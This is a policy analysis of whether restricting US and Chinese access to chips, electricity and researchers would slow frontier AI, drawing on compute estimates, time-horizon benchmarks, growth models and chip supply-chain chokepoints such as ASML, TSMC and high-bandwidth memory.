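# Whether restricting US and Chinese access to chips, energy and talent would slow frontier AI, and at what cost

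## Which inputs could be restricted, by whom, and what counts as slowing AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train these models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. All of them depend on advanced chips, large amounts of electricity and skilled researchers. Governments have long restricted each of these through export licences, planning rules and visas, mostly for reasons of trade, security or local politics. A newer idea is to use the same tools to slow AI itself, because more capable systems may be dangerous. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) made an early case for taking that idea seriously, and the options it lists include reducing the computing power available for AI through rules on production and trade.

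### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them. The developer runs large amounts of text through the model, and a program changes the numbers slightly each time so that the model predicts the text better. Later the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program changes the numbers to make whatever led to correct answers more likely. Specialised chips do this arithmetic. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips.

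Developers also need compute to test research ideas in many smaller runs (experiment compute) and to run finished models for customers (inference). Many of the public estimates of who has how much compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly in half between research and training, on one side, and inference, on the other. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that caps only the largest training runs would therefore leave most of a developer's research compute unrestricted.

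Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. By this measure, OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), about 17 times as many as two years earlier. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image generation and other uses. If a restriction caused a shortage, a frontier developer could therefore try to outbid those users before cutting its own research.

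A restriction on new chips would also leave in place all the chips already in operation. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies that about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year had been added during the year. Stopping new shipments would therefore end a period of very fast growth.

Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, shows how much electricity a single AI site can need. At the end of 2025 it held Amazon's Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. By November 2026 its IT power, which covers only the computing hardware, had grown to about 1,037 megawatts, the most of any site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at a company like Amazon, so the whole site might need some 1,240 megawatts at its peak, while the city of San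 Diego draws about 800 on average. These are estimates, and Epoch expects about one in five to miss the true value by more than a factor of 1.4.

A data centre with more power does not always have more computing capacity. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, has less power than New Carlisle at about 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes it as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a limit on megawatts would push developers towards better chips and constrain them less as chips improve.

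Researchers choose the experiments, write the code and find better training methods. Improvements that let the same compute produce a more capable model are called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from these improvements. If a developer doubles its chips and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. Restricting chips reduces compute directly, and it also slows the search for better methods because experiments need chips. How much it slows that search is one of the main points in dispute.

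Researchers and chips are also becoming harder to treat as separate inputs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* lists data, human labour, compute and coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) as inputs to AI research. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Such survey answers are a weak guide to productivity. Still, because agents run on chips, a developer can use compute to replace some of the staff it loses, but it also loses some of its labour if its compute is cut.

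### Who could restrict whom

The United States already restricts China's access to chips by requiring licences to export advanced chips and the machines that make them. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies can use more compute than is located in China, because remote access lets them rent chips in other countries over a network without importing them.

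China could also restrict US access to gallium and rare earths, though it has no leading AI chips to withhold. Its refineries produce most of the world's supply of both materials, which makers of chips and chipmaking equipment need.

Some of the strongest means of restricting AI chips lie outside both the United States and China. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced AI chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor that supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Each of these steps is a chokepoint because it has few suppliers, no quick substitute and high barriers to entry. The countries that host these suppliers could in principle act together to restrict both powers, which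 is the idea behind proposals for a coalition of middle powers. The same restrictions would affect China more, however, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

The US and China could also agree to accept caps, provided each can check that the other complies. Or one government could restrict its own developers by capping training runs, refusing to connect new data centres to the grid, or tightening visa policy. This needs no foreign partner, which makes it the simplest option legally and perhaps the hardest politically. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Washington may therefore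 be unwilling to restrict its own companies.

### What counts as slowing

People who say that a restriction "slows AI" may have any of three quite different results in mind.

Slowing AI can mean that one country falls behind. If China gets fewer chips, Chinese developers may reach a given level of capability later than they otherwise would, even if the date when anyone first reaches that level doesn't change. As long as American companies hold the frontier, restricting only China mainly affects which country leads.

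Slowing AI can also mean delaying the world frontier itself. A restriction then has to bind whoever is in front, and also whoever is close behind, or the delay will be short. If the United States restrained its developers and China did not restrain its own, the frontier would stand still only until Chinese developers reached it. The delay could be no longer than the American lead, unless Chinese progress also slowed because there was less American work to copy.

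The last is that deployment becomes scarcer while research carries on. A developer that split its compute evenly between research and serving customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could lose a quarter of the total and keep every experiment running by halving the customers' share. Users would immediately face higher prices, tighter limits and longer waits, but frontier progress might not slow at all. Because customers' payments help buy the next year's chips, the developer could keep this up only as long as investors were willing to cover the shortfall.

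Grace uses "slowing down" more broadly than any of these, to include shifting effort from dangerous projects to safer ones and halting particular kinds of work until there is good reason to think them safe. Limits on inputs are poorly suited to either, because the same chips can be used for experiments on a more dangerous model or on how to control one.

The most useful measure of slowing is how many months later the best model anywhere reaches a given level of capability. If a restriction held the frontier to half its normal pace for two years, AI would end that period where it would otherwise have been after one year, a delay of twelve months. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A claim that AI improved "half as much" this year therefore depends on the scale. Measuring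 delay avoids this problem, although somebody still has to choose the level and the test.

### Two yardsticks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays experts to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

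P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which that probability is one half. With β equal to 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour task one time in five. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, a misreading that METR is careful to correct.

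An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The test had too few longer tasks to measure much beyond that, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure is best treated as a minimum for that model, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but models remained weaker on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated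 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in METR's time horizons deserves more confidence than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time, which recent estimates put at about four months, changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional gains can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

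The gap between the test and ordinary work is larger. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35% of those of four to eight hours, well short of a 16-hour horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes data of this kind as proof that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do. He is right about the level of ability, but the objection matters less for measuring a delay if performance on the benchmark and on real work rises together. Naam also claims that the gap between the two is widening.

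The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points amount to a little over four months of progress. Being able to convert points into months makes the index useful for judging restrictions. But like the benchmarks it combines, the index doesn't show whether a model can do real work to a professional standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

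Both measures mostly cover publicly available models. Developers keep stronger models in-house for months, so a restriction could slow development well before the slowdown appeared in either measure.

### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting inputs in order to slow AI rests on four premises. Each has a question that tests it.

1. Progress at the frontier needs chips, electricity and researchers. How much does progress slow when developers have less of one of them?
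2. These inputs are scarce, and governments can control them. Where can a government cut the supply, how soon would developers feel it, and how much would get through anyway?
3. Substitutes come slowly. How long would it take new factories, other suppliers or better algorithms to make up the loss, and would progress then leap forward to where it would have been?
4. Delay is worth having. Would the extra time make AI safer, and who would pay for it?

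The argument needs all four premises, but each can be partly true. Grace criticizes the habit of treating any force in AI as either negligible or irresistible, so that a rule that fails to stop every project seems worthless, and a pause that cannot last forever seems to last no time at all. The criticism is fair, and it applies to enthusiasts for restriction too, because a partly true premise would produce only part of the delay. Grace also reports the objection many critics find strongest, which she credits to the blogger Scott Alexander: efforts to slow AI will mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, and hand the lead to others. This objection challenges the fourth premise and applies most to restrictions that bind only one side.

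Even the first premise is open to some doubt. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. METR judged that most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

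The pace of progress nearly doubled without an extra surge in training compute, and sceptics of chip controls can reasonably cite this. But training compute could still have been growing, and the AI that helped speed up progress also runs on chips. The finding does not show what would happen to a developer with fewer chips for experiments and agents. Outsiders also cannot easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

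## How much would AI progress slow if developers had less computing power?

No one has tested the effect of taking away most of a leading developer's chips, so estimates come from models. These models differ mainly on whether better algorithms would keep arriving if researchers had less compute to test them on. The effect also depends on the kind of restriction, because a developer whose compute grows more slowly than planned still has all its chips, while one that loses nine tenths of them has to start cutting projects immediately.

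### If compute grew half as fast

The simplest model comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from the fact that between 2019 and 2025 time horizons grew exponentially, and so did the compute that developers spent on research and training. Their first equation links the two:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

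The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experiment compute, λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up the discovery of ideas, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stayed constant, A would keep rising, but its percentage growth would shrink each year because A^β would rise too. Experiment compute therefore has to keep growing for algorithms to improve at a steady rate. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E.

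Suppose that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute. Effective compute then grows in fixed proportion to research compute. Since time horizons have also grown at a steady rate, F must be a power law, so every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

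Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute, so A stays fixed. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation (R²) across 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the large ones with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised R² to 94.9%.

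The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although it comes from only two model families, and many of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. But it tests only the first equation. The predicted slowdown is so large because of the claim that experiment compute produces better algorithms, and comparing models that share the same algorithms can't test that claim. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they leave research labour out of their main model, partly for simplicity, and that doing so rules out a runaway acceleration through software alone.

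They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which the press reported in 2025. In those projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under the resulting forecast, AI does not reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month until 2033, rather than 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years. The delay is shorter at 50% because AI systems reach a given task length at that reliability first, so more of that progress comes before compute growth slows.

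Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and it is now best read that way. It depends on one company's plans in 2025, and larger plans would mean a shorter delay. It also starts from an outdated trend, in which horizons double every seven months.

The newer trend allows a rough test of the model. Recent estimates suggest that time horizons now double about every four months, or grow eightfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold when they doubled every seven months. In Whitfill and colleagues' data on OpenAI, research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate until 2025. If the two are proportional, growth in research compute should since have risen to roughly eightfold a year.

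Compute doesn't seem to have grown fast enough to explain all of the acceleration, though it may explain part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips multiplied by 17 in the two years to the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. Under the proportional model, that would give a doubling time of nearly six months. The test is crude because the chip count includes chips that serve customers, and the share used for research may have changed. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in pace without faster scaling of training compute.

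Under the proportional model, halving compute growth would delay AI's progress to a one-month time horizon by about 13.5 months. METR's last clear reading was a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the horizon would need to double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)). That would take 13.5 months if each doubling took four months, but 27 months if halved compute growth stretched each doubling to eight.

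If a developer's compute is growing fourfold a year, halving the growth rate would leave it after two years with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. Because growth compounds, halving the rate means taking the square root of the yearly multiple, so fourfold growth becomes twofold. After two years, the developer would have four times its original compute instead of sixteen times.

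### A slowdown that may come anyway

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth might slow even if no government acts, because larger investments lengthen the time between planning a model and deploying it. A developer that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. At $3 billion, the developer needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $10 billion to $30 billion it may also need a power plant, which takes two to three years. An investment of around $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four to five years.

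Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Investors who want to see what the last expansion earned before paying for the next one must therefore wait longer each time, which slows growth. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the calculation, and its compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but lead times would delay it to around 2035.

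This argument depends on investors' caution as much as on construction and power supply, and the tripling of the world's stock of AI compute in 2025 counts against it. Epoch AI also acknowledged that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years, and that each tenfold increase might add only about four months. Developers can also keep their largest training runs growing for a year or two after growth in their total compute slows, by giving training a bigger share.

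Lead times matter because a restriction's effect includes only the delay that would not have happened without it. If growth in a developer's compute was going to slow from fourfold to twofold a year anyway, a twofold cap would add no delay. The same cap would add a great deal of delay if it came while money was plentiful and chip supply was expanding. Long lead times also mean that a developer could not quickly replace a large block of lost capacity, since a restriction would not make factories and power stations any faster to build.

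### Do better algorithms need more chips?

The worked example assumes that developers need compute to make algorithmic progress. How much that assumption matters depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares several. For pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, one widely used estimate is a threefold efficiency gain each year, meaning that a given result takes a third of the compute it took the year before. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold gain each year, while Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates a tenfold gain.

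Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. At a midpoint of 4.5, algorithms account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute if they improve threefold a year, and about 60% if they improve tenfold (measured in logarithms, since compute and algorithmic gains multiply each other). So if training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, AI would still progress at roughly half its present pace.

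Some direct evidence suggests that algorithmic progress would slow too. A 2024 study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together, including the switch from an older design, reduced it by only about a factor of eight.

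Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing efficiency when they varied the scale of training. They trained models of several sizes in an older design, the LSTM, and in the Transformer design that appeared in 2017 and replaced it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, which was well below that of the largest training runs, the gap grew to a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text added a further factor of 3.7, which also depended on scale. Together these two changes made up 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, again measured in logarithms.

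If that pattern is general, a developer with little compute gets less out of each new method and may miss the best ones, because a method that greatly improves large models can look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The direction of this finding is more convincing than its size. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude. Most of the effect comes from the arrival of the Transformer, and a single event is weak evidence about the effects of future discoveries. The study also covers only the period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these models were worth a tenfold increase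 in pretraining compute, though they cost much more to run.

Some algorithmic improvements help at small scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, three of them together improved a small model as much as using about 3.5 times the compute would have. It is still unknown whether gains on benchmarks generally grow with the compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, leaves that question to later work.

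Cunningham and colleagues object that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger computing budgets and looked only for such methods. If so, a lasting limit would give developers a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. The restriction would then slow progress most in its early years and less as research changed direction.

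The AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI takes over AI research, gives an estimate between the extremes. It draws on interviews and surveys in which AI researchers estimated how much more compute would help them. Their answers imply that ten times as much experiment compute yields about 2.5 times as much research effort. At recent growth rates, compute would then account for about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort, and people for the rest.

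The table applies these assumptions to the worked example, in which training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, compute growth halves, and the number of researchers grows as before.

| How algorithms respond | Pace of progress | Months from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their growth halves along with compute growth | 50% | 27 | 13.5 |
| Compute supplies 70% of the growth in research effort | about 58% | 23.5 | 10 |
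| They improve as fast as before | 75% | 18 | 4.5 |

The same restriction would cause three times as much delay under the first assumption as under the last. The delay could be even shorter than under the last assumption if AI took over so much of the research that algorithms improved faster than before.

### Losing nine tenths of the chips

A developer whose compute grows at half its former speed falls further behind its old path every month. Suppose instead that it loses 90% of its compute at once, and the remainder then grows fourfold a year, as before. After about 20 months it has as much compute as it started with. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it eventually returns to its old pace of progress, and the delay stops growing at about 20 months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to prevent the developer from rebuilding.

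Simulations with the AI Futures Model suggest that a freeze alone could delay automated coding far more if it starts early. Under one set of parameters, AI fully automates coding in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, that date moves back about nine years, to 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the date moves back only about a year, to March 2031, because developers already have far more chips by then and the loss of further growth takes time to have an effect. The 2029 freeze still lengthens the next stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, from about 1.3 years to four. The dates are speculative, but acting early matters because a freeze stops additions without reducing the existing stock of chips.

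A 2026 variant of the model combines the freeze with a tenfold cut in compute. In the median case, progress is about six times slower than it would be for a developer whose compute is frozen but not cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown would be larger compared with a developer whose compute keeps growing.

The calculation has to account for the fact that a developer that loses chips keeps its best model and can go on improving it. Many forecasting models represent this badly because they multiply all the training compute ever spent by the efficiency of today's software. If the modeller cuts accumulated compute tenfold, the best model appears to get worse overnight. If the modeller leaves the total alone, each new algorithm appears to improve training runs that ended years ago, and the estimated slowdown is too small, with progress losing about half its pace or less. The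 variant avoids both errors by applying new software only to new training.

Let X be the effective compute accumulated so far, T the speed of the hardware used for training, and S the efficiency of the software. Training adds T × S to X each year, so the pace of progress is T × S / X. A tenfold cut in T immediately slows progress tenfold. The pace then partly recovers as software improves, until X and S are growing at the same rate.

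Now compare the cut developer with the uncut one at the same level of capability, and let N be the eventual slowdown. The cut developer has a tenth of the hardware but is only N times slower, so its software must be 10/N times as efficient. Two things hold back its software progress. It has less compute for research, which slows progress by a factor of 10^a, where a is the elasticity of research effort to compute. It has also already used up more of the easy ideas, which slows progress by a further factor of (10/N)^b, where b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Hence N = 10^a × (10/N)^b, and solving for N gives

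N = 10^((a+b)/(1+b))

The survey answers imply that a is about 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. With b at 1.7, the slowdown is a factor of 6. That value of b would mean that after each doubling of software efficiency, the next percentage gain takes about three times as much research effort. If ideas never got harder to find (b = 0), a tenfold cut would slow progress by a factor of only 2.5, and if they got harder extremely fast, the slowdown would approach the full factor of ten. Holding a at 0.4, the interval from 3.5 to 8 corresponds to a very wide range of b, from about 0.3 to 5.

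Replacing 10 with a smaller number gives the effect of a smaller cut, as long as a and b stay the same. If a developer lost half its chips and its computing power then stayed flat, progress would slow by a factor of about 1.7. The formula also assumes that experiments, AI agents and final training runs all shrink by the same proportion. A developer that had been using half its compute to serve customers could limit the effect of a tenfold loss by dropping them all. Its research compute would then fall fivefold and progress would slow by a factor of 3.5, but it would have no revenue from its models.

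One simplification works in the opposite direction. The variant treats AI development as a single training run that never ends, but developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch. Starting over would set them back far more if they had a tenth of the hardware. The least reliable number is probably *a*, because it comes from researchers guessing how they would fare with very different amounts of compute, and few of them have experienced such a change.

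### Progress without new chips

The most serious challenge to all these estimates is a possible software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at a runaway pace without more chips. Better algorithms let a developer run more automated researchers on the same hardware, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If that loop became strong enough, a limit on new chips would come too late to slow progress much.

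*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines when scarce compute would hold back AI research. The answer depends largely on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily research labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with plenty of researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing its experiments more cleverly. If σ is below 1, the amount of compute sets a ceiling on research effort, and extra researchers, human or artificial, eventually have to wait for chips.

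Suppose, in the earlier model, that AI can do everything a human researcher does. If σ is above 1, research effort rises in step with A, and the growth rate of algorithms becomes proportional to A^λ / A^β. Each improvement then speeds up the next if λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, research effort stops rising at the ceiling, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible.

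To estimate σ, they collected wages, headcounts, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, they can probably substitute one for the other. They estimated σ at 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each operation got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

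The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments, which is nearly the reverse. If the true ratio stayed constant, the wrong figure would not bias the result, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly off. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham, later described the findings as inconclusive.

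Forethought, a research organisation, is more inclined to expect an explosion. It estimates the ratio of λ to β at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and thinks there is about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating, at least initially, after AI had automated AI research. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, software might then improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reached its limits, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. That range involves a lot of guesswork. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concedes that the need for compute-heavy experiments is one of the strongest objections to the idea.

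Cunningham and colleagues use past progress to examine whether capabilities would keep accelerating if human labour and training compute were held constant, which is close to what a freeze would impose. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research inputs have also grown about threefold, so they take the return to research as 1, meaning that algorithms improve in proportion to research inputs. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback loop between AI capabilities and research to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

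The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive while its models gained 16 points. That comes to about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They also expect the return to rise as models improve, so it could later exceed 9%.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents doing research still run out of ideas quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, a task on which human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This was one run on one task, but it suggests that buying more AI labour is not yet a good replacement for the human contributors' work.

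Even a strong feedback loop, in which AI improves the software used to build better AI, would not make chips irrelevant, because automated researchers run on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model, but compute still limits how many automated researchers a developer can run. A deep cut in computing power would remove both experiments and automated researchers, while a cap on its growth would leave both in place. The prospect of an intelligence explosion therefore weakens the case for a cap much more than the case for a cut.

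The models above predict large delays partly because they assume that compute is the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues build this assumption into their main equation. In the AI Futures Model, no amount of extra coding labour can raise research effort more than fifteenfold unless compute grows too. Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company test the assumption by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

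## Where can the supply of AI chips be cut, and how soon would developers feel it?

An AI chip passes through several countries on its way to a data centre, and governments can stop it at many points. A cut is easiest to enforce at the stages with the fewest suppliers. Most of these stages come early in the process, and developers would be slow to feel a cut there because the later stages would keep running.

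### From design software to finished chip

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to others. They need electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange the many billions of transistors on each chip. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold roughly three quarters of the EDA market and do much of their work in the United States. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) cites US restrictions on China's access to this software under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Losing the software would delay later generations of chips but would not reduce the supply of current ones, because factories could keep making existing designs without it.

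A factory prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals etch the pattern into the silicon, and the factory repeats the process layer by layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light. Factories can print finer features with a DUV machine by printing the same layer several times, but ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that this takes longer, costs more and causes more defects.

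ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, about 70 a year according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, but it relies on a few suppliers. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, builds the light source with lasers from Trumpf in Germany. The laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius so that they give off EUV light. Because air and glass absorb this light, it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors made of hundreds of very thin layers. Only Zeiss, another German company, makes those mirrors. The United States and Germany could therefore halt production of EUV machines almost as surely as the Netherlands could.

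Replacing ASML would probably take more than a decade. Companies were already investing in EUV in the late 1990s, but chipmakers did not use the machines in volume until about 2019, and development cost tens of billions of dollars. Nikon competes with ASML only in DUV. Canon has spent years on a method that stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but nobody has yet made stamps that last.

TSMC manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Chmura, an economic data company, puts Taiwan's share of US imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells for AI, at 94% as of January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years, assuming the builder knows how to run one, which gives a rough idea of how long a replacement would take. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley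 the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* reports that TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona and agreed to add four more by 2028. Along with Samsung's and Intel's projects, these should raise US chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030, but the United States would still have only about 10% of world output.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, so the South Korean and US governments together control this step. China's difficulties suggest that replacing these suppliers is slow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory its share could be around 1% by 2028.

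Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a common base, with fine connections that carry data between them at high speed. TSMC does nearly all of this in Taiwan as well. Even chips made in the United States have to go there for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. The Arizona factories will therefore not end American developers' dependence on Taiwan until they have enough packaging plants to handle their output. Packaging is less demanding than printing the chip, and packaging plants should take less time to build than chip factories.

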